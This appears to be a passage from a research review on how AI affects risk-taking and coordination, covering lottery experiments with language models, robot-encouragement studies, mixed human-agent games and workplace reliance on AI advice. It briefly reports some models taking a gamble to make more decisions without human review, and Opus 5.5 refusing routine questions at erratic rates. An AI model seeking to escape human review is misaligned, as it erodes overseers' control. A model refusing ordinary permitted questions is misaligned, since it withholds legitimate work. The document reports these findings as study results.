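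Choosing the option with the highest average payoff is not reckless, but it may not suit the person who bears the loss. Suppose a retired couple can take $400,000 for certain or a 50% chance of $1 million and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth $500,000 on average, but most couples who depended on the money would refuse it. A model that compares only average payoffs would accept it for them. It would do so because the prompt gives the amounts but not what the money is for, rather than because the model has nothing to lose.

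Opus 5 often took such matters into account. In one of the realistic cases, a teachers' pension fund could earn a guaranteed 6% a year or take an even chance of earning 12% or 2%. The model chose the 6%, and its stated reason was that retirees could hardly absorb a shortfall. Another case offered a gamble that would have let the model make an average of 45 decisions in every 100 without human review, but it chose a guaranteed 14 instead. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol took that gamble even when the guarantee was 34. The models' choices clearly differ, though a model's stated reasons may not be what caused its choice.

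Opus 5 was also the most sensitive to details that should not matter. Changing which option came first could move its certainty equivalent by 0.95 tokens, almost as much as the difference between deciding for itself and for a person. Its successor, Opus 5.5, refused to answer so often that the researchers left it out of their main analysis. It refused every token question about itself. Its refusals do not look like a considered attitude to risk, because on the question about human review it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the guarantee did.

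All of these gambles had even odds, so we can infer little from the results about how models treat a small chance of disaster. Mikaelson and colleagues also caution that choices between lotteries may not predict what an AI does when it works on its own.

### Robots that encourage risk

An AI can also affect risk-taking without choosing anything. Psychologists often measure risk-taking with the balloon task, in which a player inflates a balloon on a screen and earns a little money for each pump. She can collect the money at any time, but if the balloon bursts first, she loses what she has earned on it.

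In *The Robot Made Me Do It*, Hanoch, Arvizzigno and colleagues (2021) gave 180 psychology students 30 balloons each to pump, with each pump worth a penny. One group played alone. Another played beside Pepper, a humanoid robot about 1.2 metres tall, which gave the instructions and then stayed silent. For a third group, Pepper gave the instructions and then made encouraging remarks, such as "Why did you stop pumping?", whenever a student stopped before 50 pumps or burst a balloon.

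The typical student with the encouraging robot pumped 1.23 times as often and burst 1.38 times as many balloons as the typical student playing alone. The silent robot made almost no difference. Neither robot had anything at stake, so merely having a partner with nothing to lose did not make people bolder here.

The encouraged students also earned about 20% more than those who played alone, and the rules of the task explain why. Each balloon was equally likely to burst at any pump from the first to the 128th. A player who plans to stop after *n* pumps keeps her money with probability (128 − *n*)/128, so she earns *n*(128 − *n*)/128 pence on average. This average peaks at 32p, when she stops after 64 pumps. Players who stopped before 50 were too cautious to maximise their average earnings, so Pepper's encouragement to continue was profitable. If Pepper had persuaded them to keep pumping well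 past 64, they would have earned less on average.

Hanoch and colleagues suggest that the encouragement overrode what the students learned from their own experience. Students who played alone pumped less after a balloon burst, while those with the encouraging robot did not. But students with the silent robot did not significantly cut back either, and they took no more risk overall than those who played alone. The students may instead have heard the remarks as hints from the experimenters, since the same robot had given them the instructions. Repeating the experiment with the remarks spoken by a person or shown on the screen would show whether the robot itself mattered.

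Encouragement from a robot may not reliably increase risk-taking. In *Robots to the rescue*, Gummerum, Hernandez Garcia and Cangelosi (2025) gave the balloon task to 172 people, who played alone, with an encouraging robot or with a discouraging one. The encouraging robot had no significant effect compared with playing alone. The discouraging robot reduced risk-taking, particularly among people with a good impression of it. A robot can therefore also make people more careful, which would be welcome when the dangers are real but would have cost money in the version of the game played with Pepper.

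*Risk-Taking Behavior in Human-Robot Teams* (Wille, Wiese and Pérez-Osorio, 2026) looked instead at the relationship between the player and the robot. In an adapted balloon task, people took more risk when they worked with or competed against a small humanoid called NAO than when they played alone. Competitors burst fewer balloons and scored higher, and more of them found a nearly ideal strategy for the robot's behaviour, which shows that taking more risk is not always worse. Collaborators took extra risk without similar gains. NAO had no more at stake as a rival than as a teammate, so the difference must come from whether people thought they were competing or collaborating.

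### When people think an AI is protecting them

*The placebo effect of human augmentation* (Villa, Kosch and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people take more risk when they falsely believe that an AI is helping them. The researchers fitted 27 participants with electrode caps and told them that an AI would read their brain activity and adjust inaudible sounds to sharpen their thinking. Each participant completed 20 rounds of a card game with the system supposedly on and 20 with it off, but no sound was ever played.

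In each round, participants briefly saw 27 cards before the computer shuffled them too fast to follow. They then turned over as many as they chose. A winning card added 10 or 30 points, and a losing card subtracted 250 or 750. Each deck had one or three losing cards, and participants thought the AI would help them track these.

Someone who believed this was mistaken, but had good reason to turn over more cards. Suppose a deck has three losing cards, a win adds 30 points and a loss takes away 250. Without help, the first card has a one-in-nine chance of losing, so turning it over loses about a point on average. If the AI halved that chance, turning over the same card would gain about 14 points on average.

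Most participants believed in the system. Before playing, they expected on average to score 480 points with the AI and 347 without it. Afterwards, 14 said they had fully believed in the system, 11 reported minor doubts and one had not believed in it.

Despite this, Villa and colleagues found no direct effect on risk-taking. Their estimates imply that people turned over about 0.8 more cards per round when they thought the AI was on, against an average of roughly 19, but the plausible range runs from 0.4 fewer to 2 more. However, people who expected more help from the AI took more risk when they thought it was on. That fits the idea that feeling protected makes people bolder, but the researchers did not assign these expectations at random, so people who expected more help may have differed in other ways. A press release on Newswise overstated the findings by claiming that people took more risk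 as soon as they believed AI was helping them.

Feeling protected also differs from being insured. The participants expected fewer losses, but unlike the owners of a company with limited liability, they did not expect anyone else to pay for any losses that did occur.

### Telling the causes apart

If an investor's portfolio becomes riskier after she starts using an AI, the remedy depends on the cause. If the AI picks the shares, its objective or her instructions may be at fault, and telling it how much she can afford to lose might solve the problem. If she picks them herself after it praises a risky company, the remedy is to change what it says. If she buys riskier shares because she expects it to warn her before a crash, she needs to know how often it has failed to do so.

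An experiment could separate these causes by giving each person one of three AIs: one that trades for them, one that only comments, or one that stays silent but that they believe is watching the market. None of the studies above compares all three.

The distinction also affects what giving an AI something to lose could achieve. A deposit might change which shares the AI picks, if its objective included keeping the deposit. But the deposit would not correct the investor's mistaken belief that the AI can predict a crash, and if she took it as a guarantee, she might take even more risk.

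## Coordination experiments in groups of people and AI agents

In many situations, a person's result depends on what others do at the same time. For example, a driver wants to take the road that others avoid, while someone who needs a flood wall wants enough neighbours to help pay for it. If some of the players are AI agents with nothing to lose, the group may coordinate worse than a group of people would.

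Suppose a person and an AI agent play the stag hunt and both catch hares, although they would have earned more by hunting stag together. There are three possible explanations:

- Wrong beliefs: the agent would have hunted stag, but the person expected it to choose hare.
- Different decision rules: the agent chooses hare where most people would choose stag, so even a person who predicts this correctly can do no better than hare.
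- Unequal payoffs: nobody receives the agent's winnings, so the person has less reason to take a risk that would benefit them both.

An AI agent can differ from a human partner both in its payoffs and in ways unrelated to stakes, so a coordination failure in a mixed group does not by itself show that unequal stakes caused it.

### Wrong beliefs about a partner

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had 2,905 people play five two-player games for money. One player in each pair had support from ChatGPT. Depending on the version, either this player could choose to let ChatGPT decide, or the computer handed the decision to ChatGPT at random half the time. The supported player received the winnings either way, so treating ChatGPT badly reduced a person's earnings. In most versions, the other player knew about this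 arrangement and made one choice for a human partner and another for ChatGPT.

In the trust game, one player can send money to a partner, who receives triple the amount and decides how much to return. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players earn more if both cooperate than if neither does, but each can earn even more by betraying the other. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 10 units, and the other can refuse, which leaves both with nothing. The fourth game pays both players extra if they pick the same one of five planets, and the fifth is the stag hunt.

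| Game | Choice | Partner's decision made by a person | Partner's decision made by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game | Sent money | 74% | 62% |
| Trust game | Units returned, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperated | 56% | 49% |
| Stag hunt | Chose stag | 76% | 70% |
| Planets | Chose the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |
| Ultimatum game | Units offered, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |

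The stag hunt gives the clearest evidence that people had wrong beliefs about what ChatGPT would do. Two players who both hunted stag earned 8 units each, and a player who chose hare while the partner hunted stag earned 5. Hunting stag was worthwhile if the partner was at least 50% likely to do the same, compared with seven-eighths in Charness and Jackson's version. ChatGPT always hunted stag, so the 30% of people who chose hare against it gave up 3 units each, and the person behind ChatGPT earned 1 unit instead of 8. Even a completely selfish player would have hunted stag if she had known what ChatGPT would do. In a questionnaire afterwards, participants rated AI as less trustworthy and less cooperative than people.

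Beliefs about what a partner will do cannot explain every result in the table. In the trust game, the player who decides how much to return already knows that her partner has trusted her, so she has nothing left to predict. People in this role still returned slightly less when ChatGPT had made the partner's decision, even though a person would receive the money. Von Schenk and colleagues found a similar gap between dealing with a person directly and dealing with a machine that earned money for a person.

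Involving ChatGPT lowered pairs' earnings in the planet game for a different reason. It rarely picked the planet that most people picked. But in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the ultimatum game, its involvement raised average earnings because its cooperation more than made up for people's caution. Wrong beliefs still kept groups from earning as much as they could have in these three games.

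When people could not find out whether ChatGPT had made the decision, they behaved much as they did towards a person, even though they expected others to delegate to it. They played each game without learning the outcome, so they could not correct their beliefs.

The ChatGPT version dates from January 2023, and newer models may be better at matching people's choices. Models of the GPT-4 generation had a similar weakness. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) found that these models did well in repeated prisoner's dilemmas but poorly in games such as Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to do the same thing but disagree about which.

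Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, ran a paid contest in which each player picks a number and the winner is whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average. If everyone reasons perfectly and expects the others to do the same, everyone picks zero. People picked lower numbers against language models than against other people, and more of them picked zero. Those who picked zero explained that they expected the models to reason well and, to the researchers' surprise, to cooperate.

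An agent's behavior also affects how much people cooperate with it. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports an experiment in which 1,152 people could exchange messages with their partners before playing. The researchers gave the AI agents selfish, cooperative or fair personas, and only the fair agents drew as much cooperation as human partners did. The fair agents sometimes broke their promises, as people do, so their success evidently did not depend on constant kindness.

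### A warning that crowded the road

In a congestion game, an option gets worse as more players choose it. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) used a version with two identical roads. If *n* of *N* drivers take a road, a trip on it takes 20 + 80*n*/*N* minutes. Every trip therefore takes 60 minutes if the drivers split evenly, and 100 if they all take the same road.

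The researchers first had groups of 50 agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, choose a road on each of 60 simulated days. Each day, a broadcast gave the agents a tip naming the road that had been less crowded the day before. With this tip alone, the average trip took 64 minutes. When the researchers added a warning that many drivers would probably see the tip and switch, so the recommended road might become congested, about 96% of the agents crowded onto the other road, which raised the average trip to 95 minutes.

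In one run, 89% of the agents' stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. The warning that others would switch had discouraged agents from switching. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, the trip on the crowded road took 95 minutes, and a single agent who switched would have cut its own trip to 26. Hardly any switched, and all ten groups were still in this pattern after 100 days.

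People did much better, averaging about 62 minutes per trip across 12 rooms of 20 people each, the same as if drivers had decided by tossing coins. Half of the rooms saw the tip and the warning, and the other half saw the previous day's travel times. Each participant received £4.50 and a bonus of up to £2, which shrank by 2.5p for every minute added to their average trip.

Another 240 people then shared 24 rooms with agents. Each room had 20 drivers, who all saw the tip and the warning. People knew that some players were AI but not how many or which ones. The agents were prompted to consider travel times, but only people could earn the bonus. The table also includes the separate rooms with only people or only agents.

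| Agents among the 20 drivers | Average trip, whole room | Average trip, people | Average trip, agents | How often people took the recommended road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.8 min | 61.8 min | – | 51% |
| 5 | 61.3 min | 61.3 min | 61.2 min | 65% |
| 10 | 61.9 min | 57.2 min | 66.5 min | 83% |
| 15 | 71.0 min | 43.5 min | 80.2 min | 91% |
| 20 | 96 min | – | 96 min | – |

People moved to one of the roads because the agents had left it empty, not because of the warning itself. In rooms with 15 agents, people chose that road 62% of the time in the first few rounds and 95% in the last ten. When people drove only with one another, they took it 51% of the time, whether they saw the warning or the travel times.

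With 15 agents, people could do little more to reduce the crowding. If all the agents take one road and all five people take the other, the agents need 80 minutes and the people 40, for an average of 70. The rooms averaged 71 minutes. Coordination failed because nearly all the agents, who were a large majority, chose the same road, which left too few people to fill the other.

People estimated that 63% of the players were AI when the true share was 25%, and 69% when it was 75%. They still adapted, because each day's trip showed them which road was faster, so these wrong estimates do not explain the failure.

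The agents' decision rule, and how similar it was across agents, seems to matter more than the difference in stakes, which does not explain the results alone. When the agents saw only the tip, they had nothing at stake and spread out almost evenly. When they saw the warning, 98 of 100 agents in all-agent groups of 20 took the recommended road less than a tenth of the time. Among people, some usually followed the tip and others usually avoided it, so their choices tended to balance out.

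Giving the agents different information had a similar effect. When only five of 20 agents saw the warning and the rest saw travel times, the average trip took 65 minutes, compared with 71 when none saw the warning and 95 when all did. Results also varied by model. The warning added only 3 minutes to the average trip for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 minutes for Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.4 mini avoided the worst crowding when it could reason before answering. Agents using the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, crowded onto one road even without the warning.

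The comparison between people and agents cannot show how much the bonus mattered, because people and language models differ in many other ways. At the bonus rate people received, the agents' 80-minute average would have earned about 50p, while the people in the same rooms earned about £1.41. If each agent had driven for a client, the agents' mistakes would have made the clients lose money to the people who drove themselves, much as players labelled AI lost money in the bargaining experiment.

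### Paying towards a shared target

In the collective-risk dilemma, players must pay now to avoid a possible loss later, as with climate change. In the usual version, six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 of them into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, there is a known probability that everyone loses it.

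A player who contributes a fair share of the target, 20 units, keeps 20. If the risk of loss is 90%, players in a group that contributes nothing keep an average of 4 units each. The target is therefore well worth reaching, but every player would prefer the others to pay for it.

Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, used this version with a 90% risk. Some participants played for themselves. Others picked one of five simple agents to play for them, or set an agent's rules themselves. Participants who used an agent could not intervene in its contributions once the game began, but they still won or lost the money.

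Eight of the 12 groups of people reached the target, as did 13 of the 15 groups of ready-made agents and 7 of the 8 groups of customised agents. With so few groups, the difference in success could easily be due to chance. The researchers think delegation works as a commitment, because a person who has fixed a plan in advance cannot abandon it when someone else contributes too little. Only about 8% of the customised agents never contributed, so few people used delegation to leave the contributing to others.

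*Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with a less favourable result for delegation. The experiment put 460 people in groups of four with a target of 80 and a 50% risk. When players could contribute any whole number from 0 to 4, 91% of human groups reached the target, compared with about half of agent groups. When they could contribute only 0, 2 or 4, delegation made no significant difference to success.

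People who programmed agents aimed at roughly the right total, but their groups often landed well above or below it. In one set of games, the agents' groups collected an average of 79.85 units. That is close to the target, but many groups will still fall short when results vary widely. Groups that narrowly miss the target also waste the most. When the risk of loss is 50%, contributing nothing and paying a fair share are both worth 20 units on average. If a group collects 78 units, each member keeps about 20.5 but has an even chance of losing them, so the expected value is about 10.

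The agents' design helps explain why they missed the target. Their owners could set them to respond to the others' last contributions and to switch strategy once the account reached a chosen amount, but not to act on how many rounds remained. A person who sees in the last round that the group is 2 units short can contribute the 2 units. So the failure came from a rigid decision rule rather than indifference to the result.

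Each group then played an unexpected second game. People whose agents had failed usually made the agents contribute more, whereas groups of people that had failed tended to contribute less than those that had succeeded. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that people with agents saw a shortfall as a mistake rather than a betrayal. But only seven groups of people had failed, so we know little about how such groups react.

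The two experiments differ in group size, risk and the choices available, any of which could explain why delegation seemed to help in one and hurt in the other. In both, people had the same money at stake whether they played or delegated. The experiments can therefore show what happens when people must decide in advance, but not when one member of the group has nothing to lose.

Fernández Domingos and colleagues also formed 16 mixed groups, each with three people and three agents copied from successful groups. Eleven of these groups reached the target, a rate similar to that of all-human groups. The people knew that some members were agents but not which ones. They read that humans had designed the agents "to act on their behalf". This wording leaves it unclear whether anyone would receive the agents' remaining units.

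In the five mixed groups that failed, 12 of the 15 people believed that humans had contributed more than agents, although the agents had contributed very slightly more. This mistaken belief may not have caused the failure, because the researchers asked about it only after the game, and people who have just lost money may look for someone else to blame.

A reliable agent can also lead people to contribute less. *The art of compensation* models people as players who learn from experience, in groups with agents whose behavior is fixed. Groups often reach the target, but the learning players stop cooperating when the agents cooperate, so the agents' owners pay for the group's success.

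Language models seem to have a strong habit of contributing a fair share. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had groups of six copies of the same model play the game at risks from 0 to 100%. At a risk *p*, contributing nothing leaves each player an average of 40(1 − *p*) units and contributing a fair share leaves 20, so reaching the target is worthwhile only above a 50% risk. At a 10% risk, for example, players in a group that contributes nothing keep an average of 36 units each. Yet four of the five models contributed about a fair share at every risk above zero, and four of the five contributed even when there was no risk.

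Several models correctly identified the more profitable strategy when the researchers asked about it separately, but they kept contributing about the same amount. When the researchers told the models in the prompt that only the player's own cash mattered, most contributed less in the game without risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little when the risk was low and a fair share when it was high.

These agents had nothing to lose, but they mostly paid for too much protection instead of gambling at other people's expense. Their habit also made mixed groups fragile. If five models pay exactly 2 units in every round and the sixth stops in the last, the account ends at 118 and the group can lose everything. Every model had the same game payoffs, so this failure came from their different decision rules.

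### When nobody can see what the AI contributed

In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) tested whether people contribute less to a public good when one group member is an AI. Each group had three people and a computer program, labelled on screen as either a human or an AI. In each of ten rounds, every member received 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four. People saw the group's total but not what each member had given.

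The 236 participants typically contributed 30 to 50 tokens. Those in groups with an AI label contributed 0.4 fewer tokens than the others, with a 90% confidence interval from 3.75 fewer to 2.95 more. Mutzner and colleagues conclude that the two conditions were equivalent to within 5 tokens, a margin they did not preregister. Their analysis accounts for repeated choices by the same person but not for the influence of group members on one another, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger. Forty-four participants said they had doubted the description of their group, but excluding them did not reveal a clear effect.

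Even if the label made no difference, unequal stakes could still matter to people. Participants saw only the total contributed, not what each member gave. People's contributions largely overlapped whether the program always gave 100 tokens, matched the group's average or gave nothing. A design in which such different behaviour has so little effect on contributions is unlikely to reveal whether people care who bears the AI's losses.

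The way the pot was shared could also hide the effect. Each token contributed returned 0.375 tokens to every member, so the contributor lost 0.625 and the other three members gained 1.125 in total. If nobody received the AI's share, the other two people still gained 0.75, two-thirds of that benefit. A participant who did not want to give anything to the AI could withhold a token only by reducing what two people received.

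In the experiment by Makovi and colleagues, people contributed less when all three of their partners were labelled as machines. Mutzner and colleagues suggest that the human majority in their own groups may have prevented a similar drop. They do not report whether they told participants who, if anyone, would receive the program's earnings, so participants may have differed in what they thought the AI had at stake.

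### Which designs can isolate unequal payoffs

Many experiments change the agents' decision rule and their stakes at the same time. In *Human-agent coordination in a group formation game* (Takko, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2021), 30 players in three colours swapped places in a network until each colour formed a connected cluster. People could win cinema tickets, based mainly on the size of their own colour's cluster. The agents won nothing and followed a rule the researchers had derived from how people played an earlier game with a shared goal. People did not know they were playing with agents.

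All four games with only people reached the maximum score, while none of the nine mixed games did. But simulated groups of only agents also fell short, even though their members had equal stakes, so the agents' rule may have been worse at the task. The people had also played without agents first, so they may have been tired or bored by the time they played the mixed games.

To isolate the effect of unequal payoffs, researchers would have to keep the agent's behaviour the same, tell people exactly what it will do, and change only who receives its earnings. Von Schenk and colleagues varied the recipient in this way, but in games where people mainly decided how generous to be. The same approach would work in a collective-risk dilemma. For example, three people and an agent could share a target of 80 units, with everyone knowing that the agent will contribute 2 units in each of ten rounds, or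 20 in total. The people would have to contribute the other 60. If the group reached the target, the agent's remaining 20 units would go to a person in one version and to nobody in the other.

People would have the same incentives in both versions and no reason to expect the agent to behave differently. If fewer groups reached the target when nobody received the agent's remaining units, unequal payoffs would be the likely cause. The screen should show each member's contributions, so people could react to the agent's contributions as well as to the total.

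A fuller test would also vary how much money the people can lose. Someone with £1 at risk may not mind that the agent risks nothing, but with £100 at risk she might want the agent's side to pay more. No published experiment seems to have varied both people's stakes and the agent's payoffs, so it is unknown whether the inequality matters more when people have more to lose.

Writing larger earnings into a language model's prompt would not be enough to give it more at stake. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that multiplying or dividing all the payoffs by the same number changed how often models cooperated, by as much as 64 percentage points for Grok, although the change had no consequences for anyone. The five models often changed in opposite directions. Raising real stakes usually has modest effects on people and hardly changes their contributions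 to public goods. A model that cooperates more when its prompt lists larger payoffs may be reacting to the size of the numbers rather than to having more to lose.

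## Evidence from workplaces and live competition

In most of the experiments so far, a bad decision cost a participant a few dollars and hurt nobody. People who misuse AI at work can crash a server, hire the wrong teacher or overlook a dying patient, and they may be held responsible. Studies of people doing their own jobs, or competing at something they have practised for years, are a useful check on the laboratory findings. But none of the studies below varied how much was at stake, and some used exercises rather than real cases.

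### Workers who rejected good advice

Allen and Choudhury (2022), in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, studied 154 IT support workers at a large Indian technology company. Employees report technical problems in "tickets", and support staff can fix about 90% of them by following the right runbook, a set of instructions for a known problem. However, the company has more than 7,000 runbooks, and finding the right one can take half an hour. A new machine-learning tool read each ticket, listed the most likely runbooks and carried out the one the worker chose. Its first suggestion was right about 90% of the time, though nobody told the staff this.

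Each worker had four hours to resolve four tickets by hand and four with the tool. The two sets of tickets were nearly identical in most cases. Overall, the tool did not significantly change how many tickets workers resolved. Workers with moderate experience did better with it, those with up to three years did worse, and those with ten years or more did about the same.

Novices and veterans both tended to "release" tickets, declining all of the tool's suggestions and leaving the problem for later, even when the first suggestion was right. Their reasons seem to have differed. The tickets that novices released typically took about nine minutes longer to resolve than those they attempted, so novices were probably giving up on hard problems. Veterans released easy and hard tickets alike, and said in interviews that they felt responsible for any damage. One explained that running a runbook could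 bring down a key server and that "an inexperienced employee will never think like that."

This is some of the most direct workplace evidence that accountability makes people reject good advice, but it rests on interviews. Allen and Choudhury could not randomly assign experience or accountability. The veterans also believed they understood the company's systems better than the tool did, and overconfidence can lead people to under-rely on advice even when they don't fear blame. Irlenbusch cites a study of AI coaching for sales agents in which the top performers were the most averse to the AI, even though a lost sale is much less serious than a failed server.

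The veterans' caution may have been reasonable. Suppose a correct suggestion saves 30 minutes and one suggestion in ten is wrong. Running ten unchecked saves 4.5 hours and causes one mistake, so this is worthwhile only if that mistake wastes less than 4.5 hours of work. A server failure could easily waste more. The experiment counted a released ticket as a failure, but in ordinary work someone would resolve it by hand later.

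*When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* (Kawaguchi, 2021) reports a field experiment in a Japanese vending machine business, where an algorithm recommended which drinks to stock. On average, workers were reluctant to follow it, even though they had incentives to increase sales. They said the main reason was the extra work of following it, according to a 2022 summary from Kawaguchi's university, HKUST.

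The acceptance rule from *When Thinking Pays Off* assumes the opposite, that accepting advice saves effort. If following it takes effort λ and ignoring it takes none, a worker follows the algorithm only if

P_AI ≥ P_H + λ/(γ + β).

With γ = β = 1 and λ = 0.1, a worker who chooses the right drinks 80% of the time will reject any algorithm that is right less than 85% of the time. At ten times the stakes, she will accept one that is right 80.5% of the time. If extra work is the main obstacle, higher stakes should increase the use of AI, contrary to the under-use claim. But she may still ignore the algorithm if most of the money from extra sales goes to the company while she does all the extra lifting. Irlenbusch cites the experiment as an example of such conflicts of interest.

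Kawaguchi also found that workers were more willing to follow the algorithm when it took their own sales forecasts into account. They may have felt more in control, or thought that their forecasts improved the advice.

### Teacher screening in Ghana

For *Finding Talent in the Age of AI*, Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott (2025) worked with a nonprofit that places graduates in disadvantaged rural schools in Ghana. Applicants answer six essay questions, each graded from 1 to 5, and need a total of at least 18 to get an interview. The researchers randomly assigned 697 applications to three procedures. Human evaluators graded some alone, and GPT-4 graded others alone. For the rest, an evaluator gave a first grade, saw GPT-4's grade and then gave a final one, as in a judge-advisor experiment.

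GPT-4 alone raised the hiring rate by about 11 percentage points, or 73%, compared with evaluators alone, which implies a rise from about 15% of applications to 26%. Giving evaluators GPT-4's grades brought no significant improvement, because they overrode GPT-4 in most cases, and they took slightly longer.

The higher hiring rate could mean that GPT-4 was better at recognising good teachers, or only that it graded more generously and so sent more people to interview. Across the three procedures, the nonprofit invited 494 of the 697 applicants (71%), compared with about half in a typical year. The interviewers did not know who had graded the essays, so the extra hires met the usual standard. They were also useful, because the nonprofit leaves positions empty when it cannot find enough good candidates. But if generous grading explains the result, the nonprofit might have achieved much the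 same without AI by lowering its pass mark.

Evaluators seem to have rejected the advice because they doubted the AI's judgement, not because they feared blame. About 60% of applicants had used a language model to write their essays. Evaluators grew more sceptical of these essays as they read more of them, but GPT-4 did not mark them down. Evaluators were about 25% less likely to follow GPT-4's recommendation when an essay was AI-written. In the 2026 version of the paper, Awuah and colleagues report that evaluators thought the AI could not tell which signals of teacher quality mattered. The official criteria did not include a penalty for AI-written essays, though an employer might reasonably want to know whether an applicant's ideas are her own.

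The pupils had the most to lose from a poor choice of teacher. The evaluators were employees or former fellows of the nonprofit and did not conduct the interviews. They may have had little personal reason to reconsider a first opinion.

### Nurses and recruiters who followed bad advice

Morey, Rayo and Woods found the opposite problem in a simulation of intensive care, which they describe in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They asked 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses to review ten past cases and rate their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. Participants worked without AI, with an AI prediction of the patient's risk of an emergency, with AI notes highlighting relevant data, or with both.

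The researchers measured how well participants' ratings separated emergencies from other cases. Compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better when the AI's predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Suppose a nurse working alone gives emergencies an average concern rating of 7 and other patients a 4. If she did 100% worse, this 3-point gap would disappear, and if she did 120% worse, she would rate the other patients as more concerning than the emergencies.

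The losses were larger than the gains. At the midpoint of each range, an AI would have to give at least nine of its best kind of prediction for every five of its worst to leave nurses no worse off on average. Even then, a few of its mistakes could be disastrous.

Nearly all the participants were nursing students, and the patients' outcomes had already happened. The experiment therefore shows how misleading predictions affect clinical judgment, but not how nurses would behave when responsible for a patient. According to AI Frontiers, the participants did not reliably recognise when the AI was wrong; they were not careless and did not knowingly leave the decision to it. If so, raising the stakes would help little unless participants also had a better way to check the predictions.

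In Dell'Acqua's experiment, effort seems to have mattered more. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* reports that 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 résumés for a software engineering job. They were randomly assigned either no AI or one that was right about 99%, 85% or 75% of the time, and they knew which kind they had. Recruiters with the 75% AI made better choices than those with the 85% AI. They spent longer on each application and were less likely to automatically pick the recommended candidate.

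A made-up example of the attention problem behind the contracting paradox shows how a worse AI can lead to better decisions. Suppose a recruiter who reads every résumé carefully would be right 88% of the time with either of two AIs. If she has the AI that is right 85% of the time, she might decide that careful reading isn't worth the effort, because copying its answers would lower her accuracy by only 3 points. Copying the AI that is right 75% of the time would lower it by 13 points, so she keeps reading and ends up more accurate.

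The recruiters' reliance changed because the AI's accuracy changed, not because they had more or less to lose. A more accurate AI can be worth using even if people stop paying attention, since a recruiter who copied the 99% accurate AI would do better than the careful reader in the example. The risk is greatest when an AI is accurate enough that people check it less but still makes mistakes that checking would catch.

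### Trivia teams with two AI teammates

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed 23 experienced trivia players in two tournaments. The players formed nine teams. For a game, each team picked two AI teammates from a pool built by outside developers. The top three teams in each tournament won $150, $100 and $50, but most players came for the competition.

On "bonus" questions, the players agreed on a first answer, saw each AI's answer, confidence and explanation, and then gave a final answer that counted for the team's score. The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, a randomly chosen AI's answers 59.4%, and the players' final answers 81.7%. They missed 3.9% of the chances to replace a wrong answer with an AI's right one, and gave up 1.7% of their right answers for wrong advice. Gor and colleagues give these last two figures as 3.7% and 1.5% in the published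 version.

They conclude that under-reliance was the bigger problem. But the errors depended heavily on whether an AI supported the players' first answer:

| Situation | Kept a wrong answer when an AI was right | Gave up a right answer for wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 3.9% of 998 | 1.7% of 666 |
| An AI agreed with the players | 64.5% of 31 | 0.5% of 604 |
| Neither AI agreed with the players | 2.0% of 967 | 12.9% of 62 |
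| The two AIs agreed with each other | 0.7% of 417 | 0% of 421 |
| The two AIs disagreed | 6.2% of 581 | 4.5% of 245 |
| Players were confident | 16.9% of 178 | 1.3% of 632 |
| Players were unsure | 1.1% of 820 | 8.8% of 34 |

(These cases add up to more than the 1,440 decisions that Gor and colleagues report, so the rates are best treated as approximate.)

Of the 39 missed chances, 20 came from just 31 cases in which one AI gave the same wrong answer as the players and the other gave the right one. When neither AI agreed with the players, the opposite error was more common. Players gave up a right answer 13% of the time and kept a wrong one only 2% of the time.

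The overall rate of 1.7% understates over-reliance, because in most of the 666 cases both AIs had also given the right answer, so neither could mislead the players. Gor and colleagues also write that players gave up right answers more than 10% of the time when both AIs gave the same wrong answer, but their breakdown contains no such errors. The claim probably refers to the 62 cases in which neither AI agreed with the players.

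Players who were sure of a wrong answer missed 17% of their chances to correct it, compared with 1% for those who were unsure. Many of the unsure players had no answer of their own, so they needed little trust to accept a suggestion.

The tournaments also tested delegation. On "tossup" questions, any player or AI could interrupt the moderator to answer. If the answer was wrong, the team lost five points and could no longer answer the question or earn the bonus, which was worth up to 30 points. Teams could mute an AI, which stopped it from answering tossups on its own. One team muted its AI after it answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was "Christ". The clue described a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat.

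The AIs were wrong in 29.4% of their interruptions and people in 20.0%. The AIs may have been worse at judging when they were right, rather than guessing more freely because they had nothing to lose. The organisers had chosen the AIs partly for how many points they were expected to score against human players, so their developers had good reason to discourage wild guesses.

Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them on. Still, 73% of their decisions to mute came too late, and 18% came too early. The players rarely followed a wrong answer they could read, but they were slow to mute an AI when they could not check its answers in advance.

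### What the field studies cannot separate

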